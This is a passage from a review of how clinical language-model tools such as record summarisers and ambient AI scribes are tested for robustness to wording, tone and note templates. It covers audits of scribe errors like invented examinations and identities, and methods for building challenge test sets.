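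These figures are weak evidence about the effect of sentence structure, because the procedure for syntactic changes also replaced medical terms with related ones, and rephrasing the sentence was an optional last step. Some replacements changed the meaning, as when "auscultation" (listening to the body) became "stethoscope" in one lexical example. It is also unclear what counts as a valid response. The conclusion treats the measure as accuracy, but ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, older models not designed to write answers, scored 98% to 99% on the unaltered questions without any training for the task. Those scores are hard to believe if the measure counts correct answers.

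Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, ran a better test of one kind of structure, sentence order. They generated notes from the structured records of children with suspected appendicitis at two German hospitals, then shuffled the sentences. When a language model read the note and made the diagnosis itself, shuffling markedly worsened its performance. Shuffling reduced performance less when the language model only extracted symptoms, laboratory values and ultrasound findings, and a conventional statistical classifier made the diagnosis, even when both arrangements used the same language model.

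Summarising involves a lot of extraction, so this result is somewhat encouraging. But the classifier can work with missing values, so the language model could have lost a fact without changing the diagnosis. Shuffling can also obscure the order of events, and a human reader might do worse on a shuffled note too.

Testing grammar alone requires narrower changes, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) lists changes of this kind for non-clinical benchmarks, with rules for when each is possible. None of the clinical studies here isolated such changes. The effect that Shaib and colleagues looked for, in which a familiar sequence of parts of speech overrides the meaning, therefore remains untested on clinical notes.

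### Typing errors and tone

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, studied variation in how patients write. They used 61 cancer cases, each with a short record and a message from the patient, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum for medical questions. They altered each case and post in nine ways and asked four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, to respond. A small Llama model then recorded whether each response advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

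Models can give different advice when they answer the same message twice. The researchers therefore measured how often the advice changed when they re-ran the original message, and subtracted that rate. The table shows the remainder, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Advice switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
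| Colourful language ("Oh god", "really") | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language ("I think", "maybe") | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The paper's main figure, a shift of about 7% to 9% in self-management advice, counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't show how much more often patients were told to stay at home. Switches to managing at home rose by 4.6 points on average, and switches that were wrong according to clinicians' answers rose by 4.1 points. The 4.6-point rise is not a net increase either, because it excludes patients whose advice changed the other way.

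Gourabathina and colleagues call the typing errors, spacing and similar changes "syntactic", but these changes did not alter sentence structure. Tone had the largest effect, but that effect is also the hardest to interpret. A patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" gives slightly weaker evidence of a rash than one who writes "I've developed a rash", so changing the tone also changes the clinical content slightly. Capital letters don't affect the clinical content, but they still changed the advice in about 5% of cases.

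The same paper tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases, with seven of the nine changes. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points for every change and in every format, whether the model read a written case or took part in a simulated conversation. Adding exclamation marks lowered accuracy nearly as much as swapping the patient's gender. Such uniform losses suggest that the models were generally unstable, rather than sensitive to any one feature of the wording. In one format the model diagnosed from a summary of a conversation, but the researchers scored only the diagnosis.

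Tone also affected some newer models. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), emotional wording lowered GPT-5's score on the study's own index by 39%. Judgements about which problem was most urgent were more stable, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max each changing about 5% of them when stress-tested.

### Misleading cue words

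A familiar word can also lead a model to report a fact that is not in the note. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models the social-history sections of real hospital notes and asked whether the patient's drug use was current, past, or absent/unknown. Among patients with no recorded drug use, Llama 3.1 70B wrongly reported it for 66% of those who drank alcohol and 29% of those who did not. The figures were 61% for smokers and 30% for non-smokers.

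This comparison alone can't show that the word "alcohol" caused the errors, because notes about drinkers may differ in other ways. When the researchers deleted the mentions of alcohol and ran the notes again, the error rate on drinkers' notes fell from 66% to 55%. If there were 145 of these notes, which would fit the percentages, the deletion corrected a net 16. The mentions of alcohol therefore contributed to the errors, but they explain less than a third of the 37-point difference between the two groups.

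Better prompts lowered the error rate among drinkers. Three worked examples brought it down to 48%, and adding an instruction to reason step by step brought it to 34%. An explicit warning not to infer one habit from another brought it to 41%. Further training on notes from the same hospital database cut a smaller Llama model's rate from 73% to 32%.

Vocabulary misled the models in Sakib and colleagues' study, which was not designed to test sentence structure, but the error resembles one that template text might cause. Standard social-history blocks often list tobacco, alcohol and drugs together, and a model trained on many of them could infer drug use from the tobacco and alcohol entries. The study did not test that explanation. Its models also had to choose a category for every patient, whereas a summariser can leave drug use out.

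### Smaller effects in current models

The largest test of current models found that wording had almost no effect on diagnosis. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, took 400 real outpatient and emergency cases from a hospital in Shanghai and wrote each in six styles: neutral, very polite, less educated, anxious, dialectal and medically well informed. The symptoms, their timing and the important negative findings stayed the same. Some styles also changed sentence structure. The less educated version used simpler or broken sentences, and the dialectal version used regional word order. Eight models diagnosed every case in each style three times in Chinese and three times in English, for 115,200 calls in all.

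| Model | Lowest and highest accuracy across the six styles (Chinese) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9%–99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5%–98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7%–97.8% |
| Qwen4-Max | 93.0%–95.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3%–94.0% |

The English results were similar. Xia had decided in advance to treat differences within 3 points as unimportant. Every average difference for these five models fell within that range, although for some styles the data could not rule out a slightly larger effect on Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Sol. Xia left the other three models out of the main analysis because their answers varied so much between runs.

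This is good evidence that a patient's manner of speaking no longer changes the diagnosis much when a strong model gets the whole story at once. It is weaker evidence about template reliance. The models received only basic details, the main complaint and a short history of the illness, not the physical examination, which often contains a lot of template text. The cases were also easy for the best models, so a model could have overlooked a detail and still named the right disease. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the wording of the main diagnosis changed in 22 of the 400 cases. Xia judged these to be differences of detail, which would still matter in a summary.

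A keyword check gave a different result, an apparent 6.85-point loss of information in the non-neutral styles, because the models often repeated the patient's own words instead of the standard medical terms on the checklist. Hua and colleagues found the same kind of scoring error on general benchmarks.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) also found little sensitivity to wording, and its design comes close to pairing an invariance test with a content-change test. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro medical ethics dilemmas with two options each. They paraphrased the phrases that expressed what was at stake, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. In a separate version, they reversed the content of those phrases, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. Decisions changed sharply only after the reversal,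 which rules out that the models were stable because they ignored the phrases. The rest of each case kept its original wording, so the test provides little evidence about how models handle a note with an unfamiliar layout.

Rewording can also change a model's answers while its accuracy stays about the same. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four systems answered questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of their answers. This can happen when some right answers become wrong and a similar number of wrong ones become right, or when one wrong answer replaces another.

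*PSF-Med* (2026) measured such changes for questions about chest X-rays and reported rates from 3.3% to 36.8%, depending on the model. GPT-5-mini changed 19.3% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8%, but these two figures come from 500 questions that the researchers selected because models often changed their answers to them. Both studies reworded the question, not the patient's record. A summariser's average fact recall could stay level even if a rewording made one fact disappear from the summary and another appear.

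### What these tasks leave unknown about summaries

We can't estimate how well a model recalls facts from its results on diagnosis or triage. A clinical case usually contains several facts that point to the same diagnosis, so a model can miss one after a rewording and still diagnose correctly, but a summary that omits that fact may mislead the next doctor. Conversely, when a patient is on the borderline between home care and a clinic visit, a change in tone may alter the model's decision even though it would have listed every symptom correctly.

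The eye-care notes, patient messages and exam questions were also mostly short, whereas a record summariser may read dozens of pages in which the same sentence recurs. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), which tested whether diagnoses survive rewording, lists free-text notes and long patient histories among the complexities its datasets do not fully reflect. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) is closer to how a summariser is used, because it examines what models write after reading AI-altered notes.

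People who read a summary may also respond to its form differently from a model. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 act out 100 written cases as conversations between doctor and patient, then summarise the patient's replies. Medical students and four models gave triage advice on each version, and no student saw the same case twice. The students recommended managing at home over 30% more often with the summaries than with the original cases, and recommended tests or referrals about 20% less often. The models' average advice hardly changed.

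The conversation may not have brought out some symptoms, or the summary may have understated them. The models' recommendations may also have had little room to change, since in another part of the study the models almost never recommended managing at home. A tester who used only models to check whether the summaries were as informative as the original cases would have missed the shift in the students' decisions.

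## Which errors in AI-written notes could come from templates?

Audits of ambient scribes examine finished notes, so they are closer to clinical summarisation than tests of diagnosis are. Some of the errors in these notes, such as a physical examination written up after a telephone call, are ones we would expect from a model that has to fill in a form, though most of them also have other plausible causes.

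### A census of three commercial scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. Fifty-seven were mock British primary-care appointments between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The team wrote the other 40, and in 30 of them they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle.

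The three products generated 565 notes, most in August 2026 and the rest in June. Scribe A was given transcripts and generated two notes per consultation, one with a detailed template and one with a short one. Scribes B and C were given replayed audio and generated one note each per consultation. None of the products had access to a patient record.

To find errors, Claude Opus 5 compared each note with its transcript 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed each of these separately, under instructions to reject any they could defensibly refute, and GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, which the team estimates represent about 265 distinct errors, since several searches could find the same one. At least one finding remained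 in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

Two clinicians checked separate samples without knowing which items the models had accepted. A physician who co-authored the study judged 20 of 21 accepted findings to be genuine errors, and an independent clinician judged all 12 in the other sample to be genuine. But they also judged all 13 rejected items in their samples to be genuine. The models were probably stricter than a doctor would be, although clinicians may tend to agree when someone shows them a suspected error. The authors sell evaluation tools, but none of the three scribes is theirs.

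The 31.3% rate is specific to this mix of consultations. The rate was 43.4% for notes on the British consultations and 28.3% for the American ones, and it was lower for the team's own scenarios. The rate also depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers judge, as the team showed by re-reviewing some of its material.

The table shows five groups of errors that an output template could plausibly cause. Scribe A wrote twice as many notes as each of the others, so the counts in the last three columns can't be compared directly.

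| Error | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Scribe A | Scribe B | Scribe C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination written up after a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 31 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | 10 | 45 | 38 |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | Not given | 11 | 4 | 15 | 13 |
| Retracted splint recorded as applied | 11 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
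| Doctor's working diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 | 53 | 0 | 0 |

### Examinations that never happened

Scribes B and C recorded examination findings for ten telephone consultations. In one, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. Scribe C's note still had a physical examination section, with a description of the rash.

An output template could cause a model to record a patient's description of a rash as an examination finding. If the template has a "Physical examination" heading, the model has to fill that section, and the patient's account is the closest material available. The facts may then be roughly right, but a later reader will believe that a clinician observed them.

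Another possibility is that the model fails to separate what the patient reported from what the clinician observed, in which case it would present the patient's account as a clinical observation under any heading. Fox and colleagues found a related error in which a temperature that a patient had taken at home appeared among the vital signs as though someone had measured it during the consultation. It was also recorded as 13.7°C instead of 37°C. Listing the home reading as a vital sign fits both explanations, because a model might also generate content to fill a "Vital signs" heading.

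A scribe's input may also not show that a consultation took place by telephone. That can't explain the note about the rash, because the clinician had said that an examination was impossible. The model may instead have learned from other notes that a description of a rash usually comes with an examination, in which case removing the heading might not help.

Scribe A had no findings in this group. Its templates may handle examinations better, but it also worked from written transcripts, while the other two worked from audio. Nobody can calculate how often B and C make this error, because the consultations were not reliably labelled as remote or in person.

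### Names and sexes that nobody stated

When a patient's name was inaudible or nobody had mentioned their sex, all three products sometimes supplied the missing detail. Scribe C called one patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug that did not come up in the consultation. It also described a patient who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman".

Missing information explains why an AI scribe could get these details wrong, but not why it included them. Template fields for name and sex would encourage it to fill them in, as would the usual opening sentence of a clinical note, which gives the patient's age and sex. Removing both from the template might not solve the problem, since a model writing ordinary English would still tend to call the patient "he" or "she".

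Clinicians often blame errors in AI-written notes on the audio. In *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?*, a physician suggests that a scribe misidentified some women because they had lower voices. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* linked transcription errors to accents and unclear sound, and said that scribes mixed up speakers when relatives or staff were in the room. Scribe A, however, described several patients as female without hearing them, so voice pitch can't explain its errors.

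A connected patient record would probably prevent many of these errors. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities, the share of notes with an error fell from 31.3% to 27.3%. It fell to 24.8% when they also excluded invented dates, such as a specific day in August 2026 in place of "yesterday".

Errors of this kind occur in real clinics. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected comments from physicians at a large American hospital system, who reported confused names, wrong pronouns and invented examination findings. The comments can't show how common these errors are. For the product with feedback on individual visits, only 55 of 470 physicians left any written comments, and one of them wrote 151.

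The allergy field creates a similar pressure to write something definite. In one census consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Better input doesn't always prevent such errors. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that received both video and audio but still recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known", a stock entry for that field.

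### Planned tests and a retracted splint

In one consultation, the clinician planned to arrange an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, if reception had a free slot. Scribe C wrote that the patient had already had it. All three products made errors of this kind. In a related group of 14 findings, Scribes A and C recorded options as orders. For example, when a clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, the note listed both as prescribed.

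A template with a heading for "Investigations" but no separate place for planned ones could encourage the first error. A "Prescriptions" heading could encourage the second, because a list of drugs does not naturally express "one or the other". But a model could also drop an "if" or an "or" just by shortening a sentence. There may be more of these errors than were counted, because the reviewing models accepted only 4.5% of the candidates from the search for plans written as facts, the lowest share for any type of error.

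The splint error is harder to attribute to a template. The clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and then corrected themselves: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note still contained "Thumb spica applied". A template with a heading for treatment given might prompt this standard phrase, but the simpler explanation is that the model handled the retraction badly. Scribe B made the same error, which suggests that the wording of the consultation contributed. Scribe A worked from a transcript, so poor speech recognition can't have caused its error.

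Scribes also make errors with plain negatives. Another physician in *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?* complained that the tool often wrote that patients "did" something when they had said "I did not". All 11 splint findings come from a single consultation, so they show that the error can happen but not how often.

### One product with two templates

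Scribe A's two templates are the only direct comparison in the census. The detailed template produced 0.447 findings per note and the short one 0.461. If templates were the main cause of errors, one might expect a larger difference.

Scribe A was also the only product that repeatedly left the doctor's working diagnosis out of its notes. For example, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. These omissions occurred under both templates, with 30 findings for one and 23 for the other, so the wording of one template can't be the whole cause.

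These results count against a simple template explanation but do not rule out templates as a cause. The two templates may share the feature that causes the errors. For instance, if neither has a heading for the doctor's assessment, notes written with either could omit the diagnosis. Fox and colleagues attribute the missing diagnoses to the product's note format in general. They do not name the products or release their notes, so outsiders can't check which headings the templates had.

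The comparison is also imprecise because the number of findings varied widely from note to note, with a standard deviation of 1.05 for Scribe A. If we treat the two sets of notes as independent, the difference of 0.014 has a margin of error of about ±0.25, which is more than half the average rate. Comparing the two notes on each consultation would probably narrow the margin. Similar totals can also include different errors. Without the missing diagnoses, the templates would differ by either 5 or 9 findings, depending on which one had 30.

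The products usually did not make the same type of error on the same consultation. The team sorted the errors into 11 broad types and found 330 combinations of consultation and error type in which at least one product made an error. Two or more products did so in only 45 of these, though the 45 covered nine of the 11 types. This suggests that much depends on the product, but the products differed in their models and inputs as well as their templates.

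### Other audits

Earlier audits mostly found omissions. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) describes a test of two commercial scribes in which researchers and trainee doctors read out scripts based on real visits. The trainees found 127 errors in 44 draft notes, and omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven scribes on eight acted consultations, using a standard SOAP template. They classed 83.8% of the errors as omissions and 7.8% as hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the audio.

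In the census, by contrast, omissions made up only 23.1% of findings. The reviewing models accepted 6.1% of the proposed omissions but 24.6% of the proposed fabrications, which would explain at least part of the difference. The gap almost disappears when we compare the share of notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 drafts from their own clinics and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%, according to Medical Economics (2026).

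An output template could cause omissions if it has no place for a fact. The vendor paper *FactsR* (2025) says the template determines what a note emphasises or ignores. Draper and colleagues found that note length depended on the product and not on the consultation. A five-minute conversation about headaches and an 11-minute one about diarrhoea produced notes of similar length. If a product is designed to write notes of a fixed length, it has to leave more out of a longer consultation. But some omissions are correct, since a note is supposed to be shorter than the conversation.

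AI scribes have also reportedly invented content in standard fields. In the outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of surveyed staff had seen hallucinations, including some about drug allergies, weight, blood pressure and smoking status. In Reddit posts analysed in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, clinicians name rigid templates among the conditions associated with scribe problems. Nobody verified those accounts, and a clinician who sees a false entry under a heading can't tell whether the heading caused it.

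### Changing only the template

An error count shows only what went wrong under the template that a product happened to use. To find out what the product would have written under another template, someone has to keep the consultation the same and change the template.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested the effect of required form fields outside medicine. Usman gave 13 models material that could not answer the question, such as a social media post with a count of its replies but none of their text, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it could answer in prose, but in all 40 trials when it had to fill in a form with a required field for sentiment. It never invented one when the form also offered "insufficient evidence" as an answer.

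That option helped other models less. Even with it available, the nine open models in the test invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials. Most of them also invented answers nearly every time when writing prose, so the form was not the only cause. Two of the Claude models usually refused to fill in the required form.

The type of field also mattered. In a second test, on untranscribed customer calls, GPT-5.5 always invented an answer when it had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, but when asked for a quotation as free text, it wrote that none was available. A field for the patient's sex with only two choices is like the mood field. An examination section usually allows free text, so a model could write "not examined" there without being told it could. Usman's results therefore support the template explanation more strongly for fixed-choice fields than for the invented examinations.

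Medical notes provide a weaker hint. Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues (2026), in *JYVA at BeTraC*, changed the settings that control how a small model generates notes from audio. The share of notes with a valid SOAP structure rose from 47% to 98.5%, but the rate of unsupported numbers rose from 15% to 60%. The new settings limited length and penalised repetition, which might itself have pushed the model towards wrong numbers, and did not specifically enforce the SOAP headings. After further training with the same settings, every note had a valid structure and the rate of unsupported numbers was back to 15.5%, so a complete set of headings doesn't have to come with more unsupported numbers.

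A tester could check whether the template causes the invented examinations by running transcripts of telephone consultations through the same scribe with three templates. The first requires an entry under "Physical examination", the second has no such heading, and the third has the heading but states that "not examined" is acceptable.

Researchers already use templates like the last two. The prompt in *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025) lists possible headings, including one for the physical examination, with an instruction to leave out any that do not apply. The reference notes described in *From Feedback to Checklists* (2025) mark a missing section as "EMPTY".

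The possible causes predict different results:

| Cause of the invented examination | Entry required | No examination heading | "Not examined" permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has to fill the section | Common | Rare | Rare |
| The heading prompts an examination even when the model may decline | Common | Rare | Common |
| The model confuses the patient's account with an observation | Common | Common, under other headings | Common |

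The tester has to search the whole note for claims that a clinician examined the patient. If the tester checked only the section where those claims usually appear, the second template would seem to solve the problem by removing that section. The note should still record a rash that the patient described, as part of the history. The test also needs consultations with a real examination, because a template that makes the scribe always write "not examined" would score very well if the test included only telephone calls.

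Everything except the template should stay the same. Using transcripts instead of audio removes differences in speech recognition, and running each combination of transcript and template several times shows how much the notes vary by chance. The product's model must also stay the same between runs. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that different models produced different notes from the same prompt.

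The same method works for the other errors. A tester could allow "not stated" for the patient's sex, or add a separate heading for planned tests. If "Thumb spica applied" still appears under every template, poor handling of the retraction is the likelier cause. The tester would need paired transcripts with and without the retraction to confirm this. Some products let users choose a template, as the psychiatrists in Dubai did, so a hospital could run part of this test itself, but only the vendor can run it on a product with a fixed template.

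## How is a challenge test set built?

To test whether a summariser relies on the wording of its source, a tester changes the note and keeps the tool the same. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) swapped terms in the conclusions of 300 CT and MRI reports, replacing "mild" with "severe", for example, and had six language models summarise both versions for patients. The best-scoring model, GPT-5-mini, missed 23.7% of changes to anatomical terms, 22.3% of changes to the radiologist's certainty, and 21.2% of changes to descriptive words such as "substantial", but only 8.1% of changes to the disease itself.

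This is direct evidence that summarisers can miss a changed fact, but the miss rates may be too high. An LLM judge listed the differences between the two summaries, and software searched that list for the swapped terms, allowing only for plurals and similar endings. A summary that reflected the change but used "large" instead of "substantial" could therefore have been counted as a miss. The study also can't show whether familiar wording caused the genuine misses, because it didn't test the same facts in different words.

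To test whether a summarisation tool relies on template phrasing, a hospital has to list its common templates, choose which facts to test, write variants of the notes, have clinicians check the variants, and hold some back for retesting.

### Finding the site's templates

Epic's reporting database, Clarity, stores the identifiers of the templates and shortcuts used in each note, so a tester can count which ones the site uses most. Clarity doesn't record which characters came from the template, and clinicians often insert only part of a template or edit it afterwards.

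TRACE (Template Reuse And Copied Elements), the Stanford software that Cahoon and colleagues built to remove template and copied text, compares each note with the templates linked to it. It finds the longest run of characters that the note and a template share, then repeats the search on the text before and after that run, a method called the Ratcliff–Obershelp algorithm. TRACE joins matches separated only by white space and ignores any match shorter than 50 characters, to avoid deleting short phrases that give context. It finds text copied from earlier notes in the same way, but keeps the first copy.

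TRACE also has a module for notes without these records. It splits notes into sentences and paragraphs, and treats a passage as template text if it has at least 50 characters, not counting spaces, and occurs in more than five patients' notes. A hospital that doesn't use Epic could start with this module.

An invented template for a normal lung examination reads "Lungs clear to auscultation bilaterally. No wheezes or rhonchi." Rhonchi are low, rattling sounds heard through a stethoscope. If the clinician leaves this text unchanged, the match is 63 characters long and TRACE removes it. If the clinician types "except for crackles at the left base" after "bilaterally", the match splits into runs of 39 and 24 characters. Both are below the threshold, so TRACE discards the matches and leaves the text in place. A tester should keep these short matches, because the text between them is what the clinician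 typed.

In 100 annotated notes, TRACE captured 86% of the characters that annotators had marked as template text. That figure covers only passages of at least 50 characters, and it may be optimistic because the annotators worked from the same Clarity records as the software. TRACE captured 88% with a threshold of 25 characters and 79% with a threshold of 75. Two physicians reviewed passages without knowing how the team had selected them. Of the characters TRACE had picked out, they attributed between 0.3% and 6.6% to the note's author.

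Template records don't show sentence patterns that clinicians type by hand. A tester can find them with the software package from *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib and colleagues' study of stock patterns in models' writing. The package returns the most frequent sequences of four to eight part-of-speech labels, with the matching text. One sequence matched both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class".

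Part-of-speech labels may be less reliable on clipped clinical sentences. In "Lungs clear to auscultation", the software might label "clear" as a verb, so the tester should read the matching text as well as the labels. For most hospitals, template records are a better place to start. They directly identify wording that the tool will process every day, whereas nobody has yet shown that part-of-speech patterns mislead models reading clinical notes.

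### What happens when the template text is removed

A tester who has TRACE could delete the template text and see whether the tool does worse. Cahoon and colleagues did this for tasks other than summarising. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 13 facts about each liver transplant patient, such as whether they had cirrhosis, and seven facts about each birth. TRACE shortened the transplant notes by 24% and the birth notes by 31%. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed facts and false ones, rose by 0.004 for the transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for the births. For predictions such as readmission within 30 days, F1 changed by between −0.011 and +0.018.

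The models could do those tasks about as well without the deleted text. Deleting random passages of the same length harmed extraction more, so the text TRACE removed mattered less than average.

They don't show that the models ignored the form of the wording when the template text was present. A diagnosis such as cirrhosis probably appears many times in a transplant patient's record, so misreading one sentence would seldom change the answer. TRACE also left short template phrases in place, and a model could still have relied on them. Behaviour can also change with little effect on the average. For readmissions at Stanford, F1 fell by only 0.002, but the classifier trained on shortened notes caught more readmissions and raised more false alarms.

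A large fall in scores would be hard to interpret too, because deletion removes facts along with wording. If a template sentence is the only record of a patient's lungs and it is deleted, the summary should not mention them. Cahoon and colleagues warn that TRACE may also delete clinically relevant findings that recur in examination text. Rewording a sentence tests template reliance better than deleting it, because the fact stays in the note.

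### Choosing the facts at stake

The tester goes through the common templates and picks facts whose omission from the summary could change a patient's treatment. It helps to split each fact into its smallest claims and list them before running the tool, because the list settles what will count as a partial loss. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt in which a sentence about intermittent shortness of breath over two years becomes three facts: the symptom, its pattern and its duration. "Crackles at the left base" likewise contains a finding, a side and a position.

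The fact also has to be one that belongs in the summary. A good summary can leave out normal lungs for a patient with a broken ankle, but probably shouldn't for a patient with a cough and fever. The rest of the note must not reveal the fact. If the plan mentions antibiotics for pneumonia at the left base, a tool could guess that there were crackles, and the version with clear lungs would contradict the plan. A note about a patient still waiting for a chest X-ray avoids both problems.

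The summary is still judged against the note, even where the note may be wrong. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, observers could corroborate only 53.2% of the body systems that emergency trainees had documented as examined.

### CheckList and contrast sets

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for planning such tests that is borrowed from software engineering. The tester draws a grid in which each row is a language skill, such as handling negation or the order of events, and each column is one of three types of test, then tries to fill every cell with tests. The examples below come from sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative.

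| CheckList test | Sentiment example | Version for summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a simple case with a known answer | "The food is not poor" must not count as negative | A note that says "No crackles" must not produce a summary that reports crackles |
| Invariance: a change that should not affect the output | Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | Rewording the lung examination must leave the facts in the summary the same |
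| Directional expectation: a change that should affect the output in a known way | Adding "You are lame" must not make the tweet score as more positive | Adding crackles to the note must add them to the summary |

A content-change test is based on the directional test but is stricter, because the summary has to state the new fact. In sentiment analysis, a directional test requires only that the score not move the wrong way.

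Invariance is harder to check in a summarisation tool than in a sentiment model. A sentiment model returns a label or a score, so software can spot a change without knowing the right answer. Two good summaries may use different words, so the tester has to compare their facts. Each case also needs a list of required facts, because two summaries can agree with each other and both leave out the same finding, such as crackles.

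Simple cases can expose faults that an overall score hides. Two research models scored 91.5% and 93.9% on film-review sentences containing negation, yet failed simple negation tests. The method also seems to help testers find more bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model. Those who had both the list of skills and the tools for generating cases found an average of 6.2 bugs worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither, although each group had only six people.

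*What Do You See in this Patient?* (2021) describes a version of this approach for clinical notes. The researchers changed patient characteristics and found that the responses of three models depended strongly on their earlier training. The models predicted outcomes rather than writing summaries.

The contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) are a useful precedent for content-change tests. Experts made small edits to items from ten existing test sets. The edits usually changed the right answer but kept the rest of the wording, including any quirks that a model might exploit. Model scores fell on all ten sets. On a reading-comprehension test, the score dropped from 79.9 to 54.2, and the model got every version of an item right only 39% of the time. Researchers who had not written the edits took four of the tests,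 and their scores fell by at most 6.8 points, so the edited items were not much harder for people.

Gardner and colleagues advise against running a model while writing the edits and keeping the ones it fails, because that tailors the test to one model's weaknesses. If a hospital compared two products using a test built from the first product's failures, the second would look better than it is.

### Writing the variants

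In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib and colleagues put each prompt into five settings. Three of them suit clinical notes with little change.

| Setting | Clinical version | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The hospital's own template sentence | Yes, though the vendor may not have trained the tool on it |
| Synonym | "Rales at the left base" for "Crackles at the left base" | Yes, if clinicians treat the terms as equivalent |
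| Paraphrase | "At the left base I heard crackles" | Yes, as an invariance test |
| Antonym | "Patient reports chest pain" for "Patient denies chest pain" | Only as a content-change test |
| Disfluent | Random words in the same grammatical order | No |

In the original test, an antonym was meant to invalidate the question. In a clinical note, it usually creates another plausible fact, which the summary should report. Nonsense has no correct summary, and no clinician would type it. Ambient scribes do receive garbled transcripts, but speech-recognition errors don't reliably preserve parts of speech as the test's nonsense does.

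The tester should also leave out the benchmark's sorting step, which can create a gap even when wording has no effect.

A language model can draft the paraphrases, and the rewriting prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* is a good starting point. Under this prompt, the model must keep every finding, value, date, medication and plan, keep the certainty of each, and add nothing. It must also keep the same order and about the same length, so that these features don't change along with the wording. Using more than one writer, ideally including a clinician, is better because results in the eye-care pilot depended partly on which model wrote the paraphrases.

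Software can make the more mechanical changes. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a free IBM tool with 68 kinds of change, such as typing errors, different date formats and hard line breaks. The tool applies one kind of change at a time. The same settings always produce the same rule-based changes, so a hospital can repeat those tests exactly after an update. Paraphrases come from a language model and may differ between runs.

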